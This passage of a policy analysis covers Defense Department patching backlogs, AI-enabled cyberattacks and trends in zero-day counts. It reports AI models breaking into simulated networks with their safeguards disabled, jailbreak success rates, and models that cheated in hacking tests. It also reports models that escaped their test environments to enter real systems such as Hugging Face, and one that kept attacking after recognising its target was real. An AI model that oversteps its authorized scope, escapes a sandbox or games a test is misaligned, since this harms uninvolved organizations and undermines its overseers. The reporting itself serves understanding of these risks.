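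Some of the department's data is also on computers it doesn't run. In April 2026 TriWest Healthcare Alliance, a contractor for the military health plan TRICARE, discovered that an unauthorized person had downloaded information from its systems. It notified 11,844 people, according to *Nearly 12,000 TRICARE Beneficiaries Warned of Data Breach*, from MOAA, an association of military officers. For most of them, the information taken was names, benefits numbers and ZIP codes, and fewer than five had their Social Security numbers taken. Because the breach was of a contractor's systems, it isn't evidence about the upkeep of the department's own networks.

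Attacks through suppliers can exploit good maintenance. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders hid their code in a routine update to widely used network management software, so customers who installed it promptly let the intruders in. DOT&E concluded that the department's growing reliance on commercial products exposes it to vulnerabilities in the commercial sector. Patching remains worthwhile because known flaws are a much more common danger, but a fully updated network can still have an intruder in it.

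### Whether AI was involved

None of these intrusions is publicly known to have been an AI-enabled attack on a neglected Defense Department system. The official's statement on the Manpower Data Center did not mention AI or identify the intruders. The Guard intrusion was in 2024, probably too early for an AI agent to have run it on its own, although the group could have used AI for smaller jobs such as writing code.

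The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that attackers haven't used AI. A server's log shows which files someone requested, and the request looks much the same whether a person or a program chose it. Very fast or constant activity can reveal an AI agent, but only if someone is reading the logs. Investigators may also know more than they have disclosed, and they would have an obvious reason to keep a successful AI-enabled attack on a classified network secret.

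The known cases show that attackers did not need AI to succeed. An intruder who can read personnel files unnoticed for nine months has little need to chain minor flaws together. The department would have good reason to fix its logs, credentials and old software even if AI did not exist. The claim that AI has made small flaws dangerous has to rest on other evidence, mainly trials of AI systems and AI-run intrusions at other organizations.

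## Tests and incidents involving AI attackers

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network it had built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is probably the best public evidence that an AI agent can get through a well-maintained network without human help. It came out almost three months after General Stanton's speech, so it can be used to check what he said about AI.

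### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy is a cyber range (a simulated network) that imitates the IT network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, AISI had left a weak route for the models to find. It left none in Zero Energy, so a model could succeed only through unintended weaknesses.

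GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took the "five hours" reported in headlines and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI said the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before.

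Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 only about one time in twenty. The model is therefore reliable on this network. Its performance on other networks is less clear, because it attacked the same one in all 12 runs.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions also helped the models. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for an intruder. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. But the range had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in.

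Because the attacker started with a foothold inside the network, Zero Energy is better evidence about what happens after a break-in than about the break-in itself. It is still relevant to the Defense Department, because Salt Typhoon had administrators' credentials from a National Guard network in 2024 and could also have started an attack from inside.

The result complicates Stanton's argument in one respect, because Zero Energy was new, followed many standard defensive practices and had no 30-year backlog of maintenance. If GPT-6.2 Astra can get through a network like that, the department could catch up on every upgrade and still be vulnerable. A neglected network would presumably fall sooner, and perhaps to a weaker model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Upkeep may therefore do more to raise the skill and money an attacker needs than to rule out an attack.

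### Earlier tests and tests on real products

AISI's older ranges were much easier. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing a model could use during an attack brought roughly the same gain in performance. The researchers observed no plateau, so an attacker with more money could expect to get further with the same model.

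In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate attack. The table gives AISI's results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models worked without human help on all three ranges.

| Range | Task | Security | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a small company network | Weak, with a planted route and no active defenders | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
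| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an industrial control system | No active defenders | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Attack on a research company's network | Stronger controls, no planted route, no active defenders | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

AISI's forecasts have been too low. It measures progress partly by the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

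Such scores could partly measure how well a model gets around the test, because models cheat. All five models that AISI checked for this tried shortcuts or prohibited actions in its hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This is less of a worry for Zero Energy, which had no intended route to depart from. A real attacker also wouldn't care whether the model followed the rules.

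Simulations also do not show how well models perform against actual products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI laboratories, describes a set of challenges called FrontierCyber that uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of those levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

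GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty levels evidently don't match what is difficult for an AI. This makes it risky to guess from human experience which of the department's systems are safe. A model might fairly easily break into a system that a human expert would find tedious and obscure, yet fail against one that looks simple.

### Who can use these models

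OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale, and AISI said its results supported that rating. OpenAI therefore limits what the public can do with the models. It offers a version with fewer refusals only to approved security users, whom it still monitors.

The limits have improved, but they can still be bypassed with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its rules. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, there would be about a 60 percent chance that at least one worked. But a 15-hour attack would require far more than a single forbidden answer, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

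Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download them, run them privately and remove their safeguards. AISI found that the best ones were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, according to The Decoder. If that gap stayed the same, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI warned that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. Even if such a model appeared a year later, it would arrive before the combatant commands are due to finish moving to DoDNet at the end of fiscal 2028.

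### Why a cheap search makes small flaws matter

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attacks like the one on Zero Energy, counting only the use of the model. Stanton and Nicholas Leiserson both argued that AI makes it easier to link minor flaws, and the low cost of each attempt is a large part of the reason.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a route into a network works only if three particular minor flaws are all present, and that each is present with probability 0.3. The route then works less than 3 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). An attacker who has time to try five such routes gets in about 13 percent of the time (1 − 0.973⁵). An attacker who has time to try 100 gets in about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰), even though the flaws are no worse.

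This calculation assumes that flaws occur independently of one another, that no two routes share a flaw, and that defenders never notice failed attempts. The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Hypothetical network | Attacker tries 5 routes | Attacker tries 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 13% | 94% |
| Each flaw half as likely (0.15) | 2% | 29% |
| All routes need one shared flaw | 11% | 30% |
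| Defenders have a 5% chance of catching and expelling the attacker after each failure | 12% | 36% |

Fixing half of the minor flaws makes a given route eight times less likely to work, because it halves the chance that each of the route's three links still works. A defender who patches the most severe flaws first would miss that benefit.

The independence assumption matters because routes can share a flaw. If every route depends on the same weak password rule, for example, 70 percent of networks have nothing for the attacker to find, however long the search. The kind of standard design Stanton wants would probably create more of these shared links, so closing one could cut off many routes at once.

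Neglect can make the assumption wrong in a way that helps the attacker. An office that has missed one patch has probably missed others, so the three flaws would tend to occur together. Some networks would then be much easier to get into than average, and an attacker who can search with little effort could find them.

A 5 percent chance of detection on each try hardly affects an attacker who makes five tries, but it cuts the success of one who makes 100 by more than half. That is a modest assumption, close to the 4 percent detection rate in DISA's test attacks of the 1990s. The AISI ranges had no active defenders, so they didn't test the protection that should work best against a persistent AI attacker.

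### Why old code is exposed

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the risk was growing because "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" could now be found and exploited on a huge scale. His main example was the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that dates from 1991, which had received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That number is striking because programmers have been inspecting Linux for decades, although some of the flaws must have been in recent code and people presumably found some of them without AI.

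Flaws can last that long because few people have the skill and time to find them. Reviewers tend to look at new code or at parts that have caused trouble before. Nobody has a reason to reread a dull file-reading routine from the 1990s that still works, and the programmer who wrote it has moved on. An AI model can read all of the code, including the dull parts and the parts in languages that few people still learn.

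Old code also contains assumptions that may no longer hold. Suppose a programmer wrote a supply program for machines in one locked building and let it accept any message it received. That was reasonable until someone connected the building to a wider network, which made the program vulnerable even though its code had not changed. The department had this problem on a large scale when it linked its computers to the internet in the 1990s.

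According to The Record, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that AI would uncover large numbers of hidden flaws in quick succession and set off a "patch wave", a rush of updates to fix them. Organizations that can install the updates would benefit in the long run, because attackers could no longer exploit the fixed flaws.

An organization that can't install the updates is worse off once they are released, because an attacker can compare the software before and after a patch to work out what the flaw was. In a forecast to 2027, the NCSC said that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and that attacks on systems without the latest fixes would increase.

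The NCSC advises organizations to replace products that vendors no longer support or bring them back into support, especially where outsiders can reach them, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Unsupported products are the clearest case of AI adding to the risk of deferred maintenance, because a flaw found with AI can lead to a patch for a supported system but leaves an unsupported one more exposed to attack.

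### The espionage campaign of 2025

Hostile groups were already using AI agents a year before the Zero Energy test. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a spying operation in which a group it called GTG-1002 used AI agents. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the agents mapped the targets' exposed systems, exploited vulnerabilities, moved from machine to machine and analyzed intelligence.

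Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, overstated the campaign's importance when it concluded that it "completely changes the dynamics of cyberwarfare". By the company's own account, the AI followed a script, so people had planned at least part of the operation. But the agents carried out several stages that would otherwise each have taken skilled staff, and they ran on models much weaker than those of late 2026.

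### Agents that left their tests

OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026, that several of its models had used a zero-day vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment and then entered Hugging Face's live systems. A day earlier, it had described another model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

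*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found six in which a Claude model had entered outside systems. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organizations. The models used an internet connection left open through a misunderstanding with a testing partner, and did not break out of the test environment. Anthropic's instructions had told them that they had no internet access, and they generally treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

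The most serious incident exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into one company's application. A person checking targets by hand would probably have given up long before that.

Models reached real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This figure doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed, because the models' assigned targets were inside the tests and most runs had no reason to go elsewhere. The models used weak passwords and services that required no login, and Anthropic said they exploited no complex vulnerabilities. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems that summer,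 and that the methods were basic in most of the laboratories' cases.

The incidents therefore support only part of what Stanton said. They show that AI agents find and exploit ordinary, neglected weaknesses in organizations that had not been set up for a test. They are weaker evidence that agents need, or usually build, long chains of minor flaws, because a weak password is often enough. In the Hugging Face case, however, the models found a zero-day, which even installing patches promptly would not have closed.

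Neither of the two victim organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic itself found the earliest incidents, which dated from April, only when it went looking in July. In September it reported a fourth incident, which its first review had missed, according to Lawrence. If a company that keeps full records of its own agents can overlook an intrusion, an organization that rarely checks its logs has little chance of noticing one.

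Newer models may cause fewer accidents of this kind. One Claude model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after writing in its reasoning that the target was real, while a later research model stopped. OpenAI reports that in a test it based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But a model that stays within its authorized target offers little protection against a hostile user, who can name the victim as that target.

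### Criminals and states in late 2026

For months, officials had evidence that AI was becoming more capable, but not that attacks had increased much. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. At the start of November, experts had still not observed such a rise.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The statements don't necessarily conflict, because victims take time to report attacks and AI-assisted attacks could increase partly by replacing those that people used to run by hand.

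The attackers were using software, built for red teams, that lets an AI agent run an attack. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such program, Artex, which was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

The NCSC said that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker more speed and thoroughness at lower cost, but no new abilities. It said a forgotten key that "might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found in minutes". None of the weaknesses involved were new, according to the agency, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

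This is the best support in the AI evidence for Stanton's demand that the military stop deferring maintenance. It is very different from Zero Energy, where the two Astra models got past good practice in every completed run, probably because the attackers the NCSC saw had weaker models and plenty of poorly maintained targets. While that lasts, an organization can gain a lot by being harder to enter than its neighbors. But the Defense Department can't count on this as much as a private company can, because a foreign intelligence service wants that particular target and will pay for a better attack.

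British officials have given an explanation for the neglect similar to the one in the American debate. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving longstanding weaknesses open to AI. If organizations that don't buy weapons have the same problem, then competition with weapons for funding can't be its only cause.

### Untested systems and defenders' tools

No public test covers the networks that matter most to the department. The department may well have run its own tests on classified systems, but the results would be secret. An AI agent usually runs on a company's servers and needs a connection to its target, so it would have difficulty attacking a properly isolated network. An attacker could get around this by running an open model inside the network or by finding an unauthorized connection. Models may also know less about rare military equipment than about common office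 software.

AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy that will test attacks starting outside the network separately from those starting with a foothold inside it. That should show how much the setup error helped. The lack of defenders will be harder to fix. The NCSC says that current attack programs are easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be less so. It is not yet publicly known how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed if it had to avoid detection.

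Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI has argued that the models can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and understand how flaws link together. AISI says that over two weeks its staff used several leading models to look for wrong settings in its cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Defenders also start with advantages over intruders, such as the system's documentation and permission to look anywhere.

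Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because defenders can't use it as freely. If an agent crashes a server, an attacker has only lost one target, but a defender has caused the outage that security was supposed to prevent. Stanton has refused to accept that risk on a circuit that serves troops.

Searching for flaws is safer than letting an agent change settings by itself, and it could start sooner. AISI ran its search on a staging version of its platform, a copy where a mistake would do little harm. The department's old systems would probably benefit most from such a search, but many of them may have no copy to run it on.

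## Counts of software flaws and the speed of patching

General Stanton said that zero-days had multiplied by ten and, according to Lawrence, called this "a changed order of magnitude", so he probably meant the number literally. None of the main public counts of software flaws rose that much between 2024 and 2026. The count closest to his words, the number of zero-days that attackers used, rose only slightly from 2024 to 2025. But people are finding many more flaws than they used to, and a private count of discovered flaws could well have grown tenfold.

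### Flaws that exist, flaws found and flaws used

Nobody knows how many flaws exist in the software the Defense Department runs. The total changes when programmers write new code or repair old code. A better search tool raises the number of flaws found without changing the total. Some discoveries stay private because the finder is waiting for a patch, selling the information or working for an intelligence agency.

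Other flaws are listed in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalog, a public list that gives each flaw in a released product its own number. The catalog is a poor guide to flaws in software the department wrote for itself, such as an in-house payroll program, because those flaws normally get no CVE record.

Google's security analysts count a flaw as a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. The department's definition doesn't require an attack, so it includes far more flaws.

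Suppose an AI tool finds 500 old flaws in a popular mail program, and the maker patches them all before announcing them. The CVE catalog grows by 500, even though customers who install the patches have 500 fewer flaws. Google's zero-day count stays the same, but someone using the department's definition could report 500 new zero-days.

### Which counts rose

The CVE catalog gained about 40,000 records in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025. In 2026 it had gained more than 67,000 by late September, and experts projected a total of 96,000 by the end of December, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for The Record. Monthly disclosures roughly doubled between January and August.

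Disclosures of serious flaws in important products increased faster. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

The US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used is much shorter. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian agencies' networks, has kept this Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog since 2021. It added about 185 flaws in 2024 and about 245 in 2025. In a similar count, Google recorded 141 flaws disclosed and exploited from January through August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

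Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026).

| Count | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records per year | About 48,000 (2025) | 96,000 (2026, projected) | 2 times |
| CVE disclosures per month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | 2.1 times |
| Serious flaws from notable organizations, per month | About 370 (earlier record) | About 1,300 (June 2026) | 3.5 times |
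| Additions to CISA's exploited list | About 185 (2024) | About 245 (2025) | 1.3 times |
| Exploited flaws in Google's count, monthly average | 10.6 (2025) | 17.6 (January–August 2026) | 1.7 times |
| Google's zero-days per year | 78 (2024) | 90 (2025) | 1.2 times |

The zero-day row stops at 2025, but Google's other figures almost rule out a tenfold rise since then. Ten times the 2025 total would be 900 a year, or 600 in eight months. Google counted 141 exploited flaws of any kind in the first eight months of 2026, including those that attackers used after a patch came out. It attributed the increase in exploitation to fast attacks using high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

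Google can count only the attacks that someone detects and discloses. Spies often target routers and security appliances, which mostly can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder, so Charrier and colleagues think their figure of 14 zero-days in such devices is probably too low. Still, only an enormous number of missed attacks could hide a tenfold rise.

Even a real increase in zero-days can partly reflect better security. Several of the phone attacks found in 2025 needed a chain of three or more flaws, which raised the count, and Google's analysts think better defenses forced some attackers to use longer chains.

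The CVE total also depends on who reports flaws. Greig notes that many of 2026's disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink. A comparison with 2016, when the catalog gained fewer than 7,000 records, does produce Stanton's factor of ten. But much of that growth came before the current AI models, and many more organizations are now authorized to issue CVE numbers.

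### What Stanton may have counted

The best candidate for a tenfold rise is the number of flaws that AI companies have found but mostly not yet published. Ten weeks before Stanton's speech, DoW OIG (2026), a summary report by the department's inspector general, described an AI developer whose model had identified more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities during testing. The report doesn't name the company, but the description fits Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave partners early access to Mythos to find flaws in their software.

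At the old record of about 370 a month, notable organizations would have needed more than two years to disclose 10,000 serious flaws. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same products, but it makes a tenfold increase in discovery believable. DISA was on the report's distribution list, so Stanton may well have seen the figure. Under the department's loose definition, he could have called all those flaws zero-days.

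He could also have been using a classified count, perhaps of flaws that US intelligence agencies know about or have seen foreign hackers use. Outsiders can't check that. A count from scans of the department's own machines seems less likely, because scanners mostly look for flaws that are already public.

If attackers were using ten times as many zero-days, faster patching would do little to protect the department from the extra attacks, because no patch would exist when they began. If friendly researchers are finding ten times as many flaws, the department will receive many more patches, and the danger depends on how quickly it installs them.

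### Attackers take days and defenders take weeks

Early in 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which makes products that manage remote access to computers. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Google's analysts say attackers may be using AI to identify flaws by studying the patches that fix them, because this is easier than finding new flaws.

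One case doesn't establish an average. In its report, the inspector general gives an even shorter time, warning that adversaries can target a known weakness "within hours", where they once needed weeks, but cites no data for this.

Defenders are much slower. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that organizations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited, down from 38 percent, according to CyberScoop. The median presumably leaves out many flaws that were still open, so the typical wait may be longer than 43 days.

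An organization that patched the BeyondTrust flaw at the median speed would have been exposed for more than five weeks after the first known attack. (The comparison is rough, since Verizon seems to start its clock when an organization detects the flaw.)

AI probably didn't cause this slowdown in patching. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws. Organizations had more to fix. Vulnerability instances, which count a flaw once for each affected machine, rose 78 percent, from 296 million to 527 million, according to Security Point Break (2026). Proactive repairs rose by only about 30 percent.

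Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, likewise describes defenders as working harder than ever and "still falling behind". Abbasi's company, Qualys, benefits from that conclusion because it sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, but it also supplied more than a billion repair records for the study.

The department does not publish its average time to patch, so it could be faster or slower than these organizations. The inspector general's summary covers 12 reports on scanning and patching from 2019 to 2026. The department had carried out 35 of their 41 recommendations, which is a good record of acting on audits, but the same kinds of weakness kept appearing in different organizations. The inspector general chose the reports because they covered late patching, so they can't show how common it is.

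In one case, before Stanton took charge of DISA, the agency offered mobile apps with known flaws for use on government devices, including a flaw published in August 2020. The inspector general's advisory on mobile apps came out about two and a half years later, in February 2023.

Air Force officials ranked the vulnerabilities at five installations but left some unfixed because all five lacked people with enough cyber expertise, according to MeriTalk. Money for new equipment wouldn't necessarily have gotten those flaws fixed. At other installations, officials misunderstood what the assessments covered.

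### The three-day deadline

On June 10, 2026, CISA gave civilian agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive, has agencies ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can the public internet reach the affected machine?
- Is the flaw on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control of the machine?

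The three-day limit applies when the first three answers are yes and the attacker would gain total control. The agency must also check whether anyone has already used the flaw to break in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the new timetable, according to Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The law firm calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

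CISA was already setting similar deadlines in the fall. On Tuesday, October 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on an order about PHP, a programming language used by many websites, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

The directive doesn't cover national security systems or certain other systems that the Defense Department operates. The inspector general wrote later in June that department officials "must reconsider their processes and timelines" for patching, but its report included no formal recommendation or specific number of days. The department doesn't seem to have announced a deadline to match CISA's.

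The Pentagon may still benefit indirectly. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, is making new rules on vulnerabilities mandatory by the same December date. Some of the affected companies also sell to the military and would probably rather patch a shared service once than keep two patching schedules.

Stanton said the military could no longer defer patches, but CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the directive lets agencies "defer patching lower priority vulnerabilities", according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*. Andersen's advice is more realistic for a team with too much to do, while Stanton's takes better account of attacks that chain several flaws together.

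### A hypothetical team facing ten times the flaws

The figures in this example are invented. A team can close 1,100 flaws a month and 1,000 new ones arrive, so it keeps up. If arrivals rise to 10,000, the backlog grows by 8,900 a month and reaches 106,800 after a year. Even with twice the staff, it would grow by 7,800 a month.

But attackers use only some flaws. If they eventually exploit 2 percent, 200 of each month's new flaws need urgent repair. That is well within the team's capacity, but it is hard to tell in advance which 200 attackers will use.

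| How the team chooses its 1,100 repairs | Dangerous flaws fixed each month | Dangerous flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22 | 178 |
| With a forecast that catches 90 percent of them | 180 | 20 |
| With perfect knowledge | 200 | 0 |

The 90 percent forecast still misses 20 dangerous flaws a month, as many as arrived in total before the increase, when the team could fix them all. CISA's list is a more certain guide than a forecast, but CISA adds a flaw only after attackers have used it.

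The 2 percent figure is probably too high. Google's 141 exploited flaws are about 0.2 percent of the 67,000 CVE records published in roughly the same period. At that rate, only 20 of the 10,000 would need urgent repair. The true share is higher if some attacks go unnoticed, and it could rise if AI makes minor flaws worth an attacker's time.

### Why severity scores miss chains

Suppose a team has time for one repair. A test machine with no connection to anything important has a flaw that scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An outsider could combine three other flaws, each scoring between 4 and 5, to reach a personnel database. A team that ranks flaws by score would repair the test machine and leave the database exposed, even though repairing any one of the other three flaws would have blocked that route.

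CISA's four questions handle the test machine better because they cover whether an attacker can reach it. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the change as a move to real-world risk. But agencies still answer the questions one flaw at a time. The first flaw in the chain might give only partial control, and the other two might be on machines that the internet can't reach, so none of the three would qualify for the three-day deadline.

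A team could instead map the routes an attacker could take to its most important systems and fix the flaws that appear on several routes. It would need an accurate list of machines and connections, which parts of the department still seem to lack. Two other defenses don't depend on predicting the attacker's route.

Segmentation divides a network into zones and checks the traffic between them. On an undivided network of 1,000 computers, an intruder on one machine can try to attack the other 999. If the network has ten equal zones and the barriers hold, the intruder can reach only 99. If the number of flaws per computer then rose tenfold, the intruder would have about as many to try as on the undivided network.

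In practice, barriers between network zones have gaps because people and programs need to work across them, and a stolen administrator's password may give an intruder access to every zone. The inspector general warned that intruders could use weaknesses in the department's ordinary systems as a "pivot point" into national security systems.

Automatic patching reduces the number of flaws a team has to fix by hand. The hypothetical team treats each flaw as a separate job, but one operating system update can fix a hundred. If automatic updates fixed 9,000 of the 10,000 new flaws, the team would have 1,000 left and could keep up again. Automatic updates also fix the minor flaws that a ranking would leave for later, which makes them especially useful against attacks that chain flaws together.

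Automatic updates can restart a machine in the middle of an operation or spread a bad update quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Installing each update on a small group of machines first would catch many of the faults but delay the wider rollout by a few hours or days. That delay is reasonable for office laptops, but a person would still need to choose when to update a radio circuit serving troops in combat.

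### Whether finding more flaws makes software safer

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke at the same conference as Stanton and was less gloomy about AI's effects. *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (Starks, 2026) reports his view that AI was exposing long-standing flaws, not creating new ones. If he is right, a rising CVE count partly reflects old flaws being found and fixed. Once a software maker patches a flaw, spies can no longer keep it secret for later use against updated systems.

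Web browsers offer some evidence that sustained security work helps. They accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days Google counted in 2025, down markedly from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think efforts to harden browsers are working, though they add that attackers have also become better at hiding. Browsers are unusually easy to protect because their makers are rich and most browsers update themselves.

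Attackers can search with AI too. Google reported in May that it had found an attacker with code for exploiting a zero-day flaw, and that it believed the code was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google said its discovery may have prevented that. If attackers and software makers are searching the same code, whichever finds a flaw first benefits. The makers have an advantage because they can search before releasing a product. CISA has a program, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the discovery of flaws, according to Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026).

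Customers gain only when they install the patches. Suppose a program contains 100 unknown flaws, and its maker finds and patches 60. A customer who updates at once has 40 flaws left, none of them public, while one who waits still has all 100, and attackers can now read about 60 of them. For example, an AI agent looking for flaws to report was the first to find the BeyondTrust flaw, but attackers were using it within days.

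Organizations running unsupported software are as exposed as those that delay patching, but permanently. CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, as Wiley Rein notes, and a three-day patching deadline doesn't help with them. The problem extends beyond office computers. Bernstein (2026) reported on December 3 in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that defense leaders were working to secure legacy hardware against cyber threats.

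Publishing a flaw helps the owner of an unsupported server a little by showing which feature to switch off or which connection to cut, though the server may not be able to do its job afterward.

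## Repair programs and their results so far

The Defense Department has programs to deal with late patching, replacement and redesign, but it has published more plans and deadlines than results. Officials have reported some progress, including DISA's move of more than 40,000 users to DoDNet by March 2026. The main measured result is that the department had completed 14 percent of the activities in its 2027 zero trust target by February 2025.

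| Program | Scope | Public cost | Deadline | Latest known status | Delay it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to DoDNet | About 231,000 users in 11 combatant commands | None | End of fiscal 2028 | Looking for contractors, August 2026 | Late redesign, some late replacement |
| Zero trust for IT | All unclassified and secret networks | No separate total | End of fiscal 2027 | 14 percent of activities complete, February 2025 | Late redesign |
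| Approval reform | Software on the department's networks | None | None given | Changes in preparation, March 2026 | Late patching and late replacement |
| Zero trust for base controls and weapons | Utilities, shipyards, medical devices, weapons | None | 2030 for base controls, 2035 for weapons | Guidance for base controls issued by December 2025 | Late redesign |
| Army AI agents | The Army's part of the networks | None | None given | Supervised use, October 2026 | None directly |

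Without the costs, outsiders can't tell whether these programs have enough money or could lose it to the next emergency.

### Moving the combatant commands to DoDNet

Harper reports that Kirsten Davies's directive on the combatant commands' move to DoDNet covers "common-use IT", presumably things such as laptops, email and shared files. A command's specialized mission software could stay where it is, along with any backlog of upgrades.

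DISA wants one contractor to find each command's devices, move them to DoDNet and hand them over to the staff who will run them. It asked companies about their experience replacing hardware during such a move, so the project may also include some overdue replacements. Patching should get easier once the commands share a standard setup.

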